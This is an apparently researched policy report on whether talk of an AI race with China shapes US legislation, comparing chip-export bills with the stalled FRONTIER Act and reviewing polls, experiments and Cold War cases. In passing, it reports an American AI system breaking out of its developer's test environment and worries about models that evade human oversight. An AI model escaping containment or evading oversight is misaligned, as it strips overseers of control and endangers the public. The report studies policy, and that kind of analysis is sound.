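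None of the six sponsors named China in the statements they released with the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest, saying that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries," which makes the race a reason for safety rules. But Houchin's main example was an American AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, which would be a reason for safety rules even if America had no rival (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

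House leaders sent the bill to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that neither had acted on it by September. On 16 September, four days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure about electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

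### Chip bills move faster

On 12 January the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. American export controls covered the shipment of an advanced chip to China but not a Chinese company's use of the same chip over the internet. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use as well.

In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), every speaker in the debate supports the bill, and most talk about China. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, says it will keep the centre of the AI revolution in "Silicon Valley, not Xinjiang". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, uses his time to attack Trump for cancelling Biden's limits on chip exports.

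Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, talked about the dangers of AI itself. He did not want foreign adversaries to use American chips to train models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or "evade human oversight". The FRONTIER Act covers nearly the same dangers. But under Lawler's bill, a Chinese company renting chips to train such a model might need a licence, while an American company training an identical one would have no new duty. This is the clearest example of redirection, although an amendment to export law is not a natural place to regulate American laboratories.

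Nine days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, sponsored the bill. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported a vote of 42 to 2, with Barr and Rich McCormick of Georgia against and Darrell Issa of California voting present. Democrats backed the bill after members added a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

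This vote is better evidence than most that concern about China can affect what legislators do. Trump had just decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and many of his supporters thought the bill undermined his authority, but most of the committee's Republicans voted for it. They evidently weren't persuaded by the administration's argument, which Lawfare described, that selling chips to China is better than leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers.

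It is less clear that rhetoric made the difference. A bill about selling chips to China would be about China with or without talk of a race, and a member could support it simply because the chips might help the Chinese army. At a Hudson Institute event in June, Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", but he also argued more plainly that chips sold for civilian use would end up in military use. He blamed Congress's slowness partly on members who didn't know enough about AI to understand the threat, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026).

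### The route through the defence bill

In July congressional leaders planned to add three chip bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage".

The three bills work at different points in the supply chain. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described them as they stood on 4 December:

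- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which is shorter than the two years in the House committee's version. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
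- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Some of their allies also wanted America to stay ahead. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued that a defence bill without the chip provisions would protect American technology and avoid harming the chip industry.

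In November a scandal involving Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, strengthened the case for chip controls. Dille (2026) called that month's rule on remote access to chips the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The administration was now restricting by regulation much of what Lawler's bill, still in the Senate Banking Committee in April, would have covered. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

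Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that on 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He then opened a televised hearing where Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the Senate's AI Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and was now claiming to support it.

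That earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, had failed to get into the defence bill a year before. Its supporters made the same argument about China in 2025 as in 2026, so the argument can't explain why the second attempt went better. Leaders already planned to include the chip bills four months before the scandal, so the scandal may have mattered mainly in winning over Scott. Nvidia also had less to lose, because it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still made $2.4 billion from weaker chips in its latest quarter.

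Gold reported in September that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Depending on its terms, an exemption could remove a legal obstacle to the coordination Amodei wanted.

### Comparing the votes

AI measures other than chip controls also won large majorities in 2026. In June the House Science Committee approved several bills on AI security and transparency with no votes against. The table combines those votes, as listed by the committee's Republicans, with the votes on China.

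| Measure | What it would do | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let officials control foreign use of American chips over the internet | House, 369–22 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Restrict chip sales to adversaries | House committee, 42–2, one present |
| A bill on China's AI capabilities | Commission a report | House committee, 47–0 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Expand federal work on AI risks | House committee, 29–0 |
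| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws | House committee, 29–0 |
| READ AI Models Act | Develop voluntary templates for documenting models | House committee, 35–0 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety frameworks and audits | None by September |

Members readily voted for safety work that was voluntary or done by the government, but the bill that would impose requirements on American AI developers has not had a vote. We would expect this pattern if the race argument leads members to restrict China but not to regulate American laboratories.

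Several other factors could also explain this. Mast could schedule a vote on his own bill because he chaired the committee responsible for it. Obernolte and Trahan needed Guthrie to schedule theirs, and Guthrie, who had put the ten-year ban on state laws into the House budget bill in 2025, may simply have disliked their approach. The bills also impose costs on different companies. Chip controls cost Nvidia, AMD and ASML money, but American AI developers, including Anthropic, which wants the controls, gain from weaker Chinese competitors. The FRONTIER Act would impose its costs on the developers.

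It also combines safety duties with preemption, so some people who want strict safety rules have a reason to oppose it. Supporters of the chip bills don't have to give up anything comparable. A cleaner comparison would need a bill that imposed audits without preempting state laws, and a chairman willing to bring it to a vote.

### Why Congress rarely votes on safety duties

Party leaders and committee chairs usually bring up bills they expect to pass. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so they can't show whether rhetoric affects how members vote. In a 47–0 vote, a member who mentions China in every speech and one who never mentions it have voted the same way. Even the 369–22 vote doesn't help much, because all 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), and none explained their opposition during the debate.

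Committees also make important choices without recording who supported them. At the June meeting, the Science Committee agreed by voice vote to have CAISI study trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Such systems are close to the danger that worried Amodei in September. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million, so the committee didn't vote on it.

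If Congress passes the three chip bills as part of the defence bill, the vote will be weak evidence of members' views on chips, just as the 2025 budget vote was weak evidence of their views on preemption.

The effect of race talk that most worries its critics may also leave the least evidence. A chairman might never schedule a safety bill because he thinks it would help China, or because he knows opponents would say so. The argument would then have stopped a safety duty without changing any recorded vote, and a study of roll calls could not distinguish this from the argument having no effect.

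Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying decisions that members make individually, such as sponsoring a bill, signing a letter to House leaders or filing an amendment. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are too few for statistical analysis, but they include three Republicans who were willing to publicly support mandatory audits in an election year.

### The election and 2027

Democrats won in November and will replace Guthrie, Mast and Scott as committee chairs in January, which will make the next comparison harder. If a bill requiring audits then gets a vote, it will most likely be because a new chair scheduled it.

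In September, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on export controls during Xi's visit (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). If Democrats controlled congressional hearings, they could give that criticism much more time. Congress might then both talk more about China and vote more on AI safety. Someone looking only at the totals could conclude that the rivalry had made legislators more careful, when Democratic control could explain both increases.

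Bills that don't pass by early January expire when the current Congress ends, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. If they keep the text nearly the same, researchers could check which members who serve in both Congresses newly support it. That would rule out turnover in membership as the cause of a change in support, but not new leaders, the summer's AI incidents or the possibility of a presidential veto.

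## Experiments, polls and roll-call studies of the foreign-threat argument

An experiment can provide the comparison group that voting records lack, because researchers randomly choose who hears the argument about a race with China. Those who hear it and those who don't should then differ only by chance in party, income and other traits. Researchers have tested warnings about China in this way, but a limited search found no experiment that measured whether the warnings change support for safety rules on American AI companies.

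### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came fairly close in 2018, when they surveyed 2,000 Americans. They published the results in 2019 in a report that includes GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group then went straight to the questions. The other three groups first read a short news article, which made one of these arguments:

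- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China (with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official).
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (with a quotation from Elon Musk).
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for the good of all (with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking).

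Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This doesn't mean that 27 in every 100 people changed their minds. The article about staying ahead of China had no measurable effect on either answer.

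Even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested how people who already had the race framing in mind responded to a further argument for or against racing. It can't show what the framing itself does, so it doesn't establish that the race argument doesn't work.

The Musk result also deserves some caution. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. The Hawking article also warned of war and had no clear effect, so the result may partly depend on Musk or on the exact wording.

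The larger problem is that Zhang and Dafoe's questions did not directly measure support for domestic safety rules. A person can want more military AI and also want companies to test their models before release. The statement on cooperation was more relevant to safety, since it gave common safety standards with China as an example, but someone could reject it out of distrust of Beijing and still want strict rules at home.

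Participants' support for racing was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. According to GovAI's appendix, it was only −0.12 among people who read the Musk article.

More recent experiments have covered either rivalry or regulation. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, describes a 2025 pilot that asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology, and varied who owned it. Average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 when an American company owned it and 2.6 when the owner came from a competing country. This is evidence that rivalry makes people warier of foreign technology, but it isn't evidence about their views on rules for American developers.

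*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment in which people judged packages of AI regulations. The experiment varied the features of the packages but not whether China was mentioned. In the same survey, general support for regulating AI was highest in Britain and the two countries said to be racing each other, China and the United States.

### What the polls asked

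Pollsters have asked voters much more directly to choose between safety and beating China. TIME's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* reported a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants "a more cautious path" for AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes surveys by Swartz's own polling company, Change Research. America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", asked about limits on AI before and after raising the threat from China.

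Other surveys asked about American leadership without mentioning any downside. They include RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | What people chose between or rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | 1,040 Americans | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
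| The same poll | The same | Using America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or outpacing China | 50% to 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if they might give China the lead, or fewer rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, before raising China | Size and date not in its summary | Policies that limit rapid AI development, or policies that allow it | 66% to 19% |
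| The same poll, after raising China | The same | The same choice | 50% to 33% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of American leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very important; 22% not too or not at all |

The AI Policy Institute's wording made caution easy to choose, because respondents could do so without accepting that America would fall behind. One cautious option was described as protecting America from foreign adversaries, so a voter could choose it because of China. In the other, America was already ahead and would use its position to enforce "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" on everyone. The poll is decent evidence that voters like safety presented as national security, but weaker evidence for TIME's conclusion that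 they reject the argument for racing.

Change Research told respondents that stricter rules meant "potentially" giving up the lead in AI, and a majority still chose them. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but they were less keen than Democrats. The poll is a harder test of support for regulation than one that omits this risk, although "potentially" giving up the lead sounds milder than losing it.

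RAND asked whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest America must win, and answered with "a resounding yes". But in March of the same spring, a majority in another Change Research survey preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so people can want both stricter rules and the lead. RAND didn't ask what people would give up for the lead.

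Similar poll questions can produce misleadingly different headline figures. RAND's figure is 72% and Pew's is 43%, but adding the 34% of Pew's respondents who called American leadership "somewhat" important brings Pew's to 77%.

Groups with a stake in the answer paid for several of these polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI will take their work. The results may still be accurate, but the sponsors chose the wording and decided which results to publicise.

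### A majority can hide a large effect

A forced-choice question shows which of two options people prefer after hearing both. Because every respondent hears about China, the question can't show what they would have preferred if China had not been mentioned.

Most voters can favor stricter rules in a poll even when a warning about China greatly reduces support for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random half of the sample reads a question warning that China might take the lead, and 60% of them choose stricter rules. The other half reads the question without the warning, and 80% choose stricter rules. The warning would have lowered support by 20 percentage points, but a newspaper that saw only the 60% figure would report that voters reject the China argument.

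In a poll from America's New Majority Project, support for limiting rapid AI development fell by 16 points after people considered the Chinese threat, and support for developing AI quickly rose by 14 points. Half the sample still preferred limits. The shift is the best polling evidence that the China argument weakens support for AI rules.

Still, the 14-point shift isn't a reliable measure of the argument's effect, because the pollsters raised the Chinese threat with everyone and so had no comparison group. Some people may change their answer just because they are asked again and think the pollster expects them to reconsider. If 6% of the sample would have moved towards rapid development after a second question that didn't mention China, the argument would account for only 8 of the 14 points. The pollsters could have settled this at almost no extra cost by asking a random half of the sample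 about China first and the other half about something else.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Of these voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with David Sacks's call to "help our companies win" and clear away red tape, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment. However, the Sacks quotation doesn't mention China, and few people would want to disagree with moral discernment.

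Toscano and Stone's organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes preemption and also polled voters on it repeatedly in 2025. Its *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that voters still opposed preemption by three to one when Republicans tried to add it to the defence bill. Months of warnings about China had not visibly reduced the opposition, though it might have been stronger without them.

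### An experiment on legislators

Legislators could react differently from voters, and one large experiment tested how they respond to competition with China. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They describe the results in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

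The emails varied at random in content and framing. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. Some presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and others as a social and ethical issue. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error.

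Schiff and Schiff counted how often legislators' offices clicked on links in emails and signed up for or attended a webinar. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that stories raised this engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with emails that only introduced the think tank sending them. Emails about competition and emails about ethics did equally well, and legislators' party made no difference.

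This result counts against the idea that rivalry with China is especially effective at getting legislators' attention. But clicking on a link about competition with China doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and an aide may have been the one who clicked. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when most state legislators had never had to vote on an AI bill.

A researcher could adapt the method to safety rules. Half the legislators would receive a neutral summary of a real testing bill, and the other half would receive the same summary with a warning about China. Both groups would say whether they supported the bill. If all 7,300 answered and support was around 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 2.3 percentage points. If only a tenth answered, it would be about 7 points. Congress is too small for this to work well, because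 even if all 535 members replied, the margin would be about 8.5 points, and researchers could easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

### Do foreign threats bring the parties together?

A related belief is that a dangerous foreign rival makes American politicians set aside party differences. If so, talk about China might help a safety law pass by giving both parties a common cause. Myrick tested this belief in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), using congressional speeches, opinion polls and an experiment.

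To study speeches, Myrick collected what members of Congress said about the 30 countries that set off 71 security crises between 1873 and 2015. A computer program then predicted each speaker's party from the words. Accuracy no better than a coin toss meant that the parties talked about the country in the same way, and higher accuracy meant that their language differed more.

The program's accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points during a crisis. The drop shrank or disappeared once Myrick controlled for changes that affected speech about all countries at once. Much of the apparent unity came from crises before 1940, and recent crises have tended to coincide with slightly more division.

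Myrick used speeches because Congress rarely votes on foreign adversaries. From 2000 to 2015, the United States went through four nuclear crises with North Korea. Congress held only 18 roll-call votes related to the country in that period, but members gave 4,468 speeches that discussed it. A unanimous vote can also hide a dispute, since legislators who disagree about what to do may settle for a resolution that condemns the adversary. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for a report on China's AI capabilities could be a similar case.

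Among the public, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president narrowed slightly during crises. By the next Gallup survey, usually a week or two later, half of the narrowing had disappeared and the rest could have been chance. Elections and polarisation in Congress explained far more of the gap than crises did.

The experiment, in June 2019, is the most relevant to talk of a race. Myrick had most of a sample of 2,500 adults read a summary of real intelligence findings about China, while the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, Republicans and Democrats differed in how threatening they found China. That gap was about a third as large among people whose summary named nonpartisan experts as its source, and about twice as large among people whose summary named the Trump administration. In this last group, Republicans became more worried and Democrats didn't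 change their minds.

Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding warnings from the Biden administration (*Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*). This time, the source of the warning made little difference. Warnings from Trump, Biden or experts all raised support in both parties for measures such as higher military spending, less trade with China and less scientific exchange. Yeung and Xu think the parties had come to agree about China since 2019. But as in Myrick's experiment, the warnings did not make Democrats and Republicans like each other more.

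Yeung and Xu's results resemble what Congress did in 2026. All the measures the two researchers asked about either restrict China or strengthen America, and people who read a warning wanted more of them. A legislator who reacted the same way would show redirection, voting for chip controls without changing position on audits for OpenAI. Nobody in either experiment had to say whether American companies should face stricter or looser rules.

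### Roll calls on AI bills

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), the best roll-call study of AI, covers 32 final votes on AI bills in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI, while votes on bills to promote AI's economic development showed no clear party pattern. The study does not test the foreign-threat argument, but it shows that such a test would have to rule out party and ideology as explanations for legislators' votes.

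Voting on AI also became more partisan over those four years, before most state legislators had heard the argument that their bills might help China win. Party could therefore explain both a legislator's talk about China and a vote against safety rules. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how such partisanship develops, using a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

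### Sputnik, the missile gap and the test ban

People who describe an AI race often compare it with the Cold War. Transformer found an early example in *The Atlantic*, where a sponsored article by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS presented the AI contest as at least as consequential as the space race. The comparison is useful because historians know how the Cold War turned out, and that rivalry preceded both arms build-ups and a major safety agreement.

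The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science teaching and student loans. Supporters of federal money for schools had been trying to pass such laws for years, so Sputnik is a good example of a foreign threat getting an existing proposal through Congress. But Congress was spending money, which is easier than imposing requirements on an industry that can lobby against them.

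John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking America in long-range nuclear missiles. This fear helped to start an American build-up. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that America was well ahead, yet Kennedy's administration went on to plan a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Better estimates of Chinese AI might likewise do little to change American policy if companies, agencies or politicians have other reasons to support it.

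In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. US-Soviet hostility had been about as intense as it ever got, but it did not prevent a safety agreement. The near-disaster over Cuba may even have helped, as may parents' worries about radioactive fallout in milk.

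The treaty reduced the public's exposure to fallout but didn't end the arms race. America's military chiefs supported it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both countries kept improving their weapons.

Rivalry alone evidently doesn't determine whether a government will be careful. But three famous cases can't show how often rivalry leads to build-ups or agreements. Myrick also warns that scholars have used the Soviet threat both to develop and to test the theory that threats unite Americans.

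The test ban restrained the Soviet Union as well as the United States, while an American law on testing AI models would bind Chinese developers only if they did business in America. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, but training an AI model produces no fallout to detect. Senators who supported the treaty could therefore argue that it gave the Soviet Union no advantage. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would find it harder to argue the same about China. The treaty is more like the agreement between governments that Dario Amodei proposed as the last step of his plan.

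Governments also controlled nuclear weapons, whereas companies own the strongest AI models. None of the experiments on China tested company executives or directors, who know far more about their rivals than survey participants do and have far more to lose.

Researchers could still run a simple experiment in which they tell AI executives that a competitor is about to release a powerful model and ask how long they would keep testing their own. Half the executives would be told that the competitor was Chinese, and the other half that it was American. If both groups gave the same answers, ordinary competition would explain the pressure to hurry. Executives might say they would test for longer than they really would, but both groups would have the same reason to do so.

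### How the argument could work on officials anyway

Most voters in these polls want AI rules, even when pollsters mention China. Officials may still be largely free to ignore that preference, because a voter who prefers stricter rules may choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

Officials also hear and use the argument more than the public does. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019. About 13% of messages from members of Congress presented AI as an international competition, compared with 4% of messages from the public. Public attention to AI tended to rise before congressional attention did, but when Schiff analyzed each subject separately, this held only for AI's economic side.

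Schiff suggests that politicians may privately rely more on military and economic specialists when international competition is at stake, though the tweets can't show whom politicians consult. If Schiff is right, the foreign-threat argument only has to persuade a few people. Trump postponed his order on testing AI models after a phone call from Sacks, which is consistent with this explanation.

The foreign-threat argument could also affect which questions officials ask. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the race framing was "incomplete" because it captures the urgency of computing power, talent and military uses but leaves out much of AI policy. A committee that thinks of AI mainly as a race may hear from chip experts and generals and spend little time on whether companies can control their models.

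Fear of blame might also matter. A senator who votes for a testing law can expect opponents to bring up that vote if China takes the lead, but if a senator votes against the law and a model then causes a disaster, the company will probably get most of the blame. None of the studies here measures this fear. The AI incidents of 2026 may also have made opposing safety rules riskier.

The polls make it harder to believe that the China argument protects politicians from voters' criticism. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* calls preemption without federal standards "a losing argument", even though the conservative think tank also wants America to win the AI race. But an official may need the excuse to satisfy party leaders, donors or the president more than the public, and a poll of voters would not show that.
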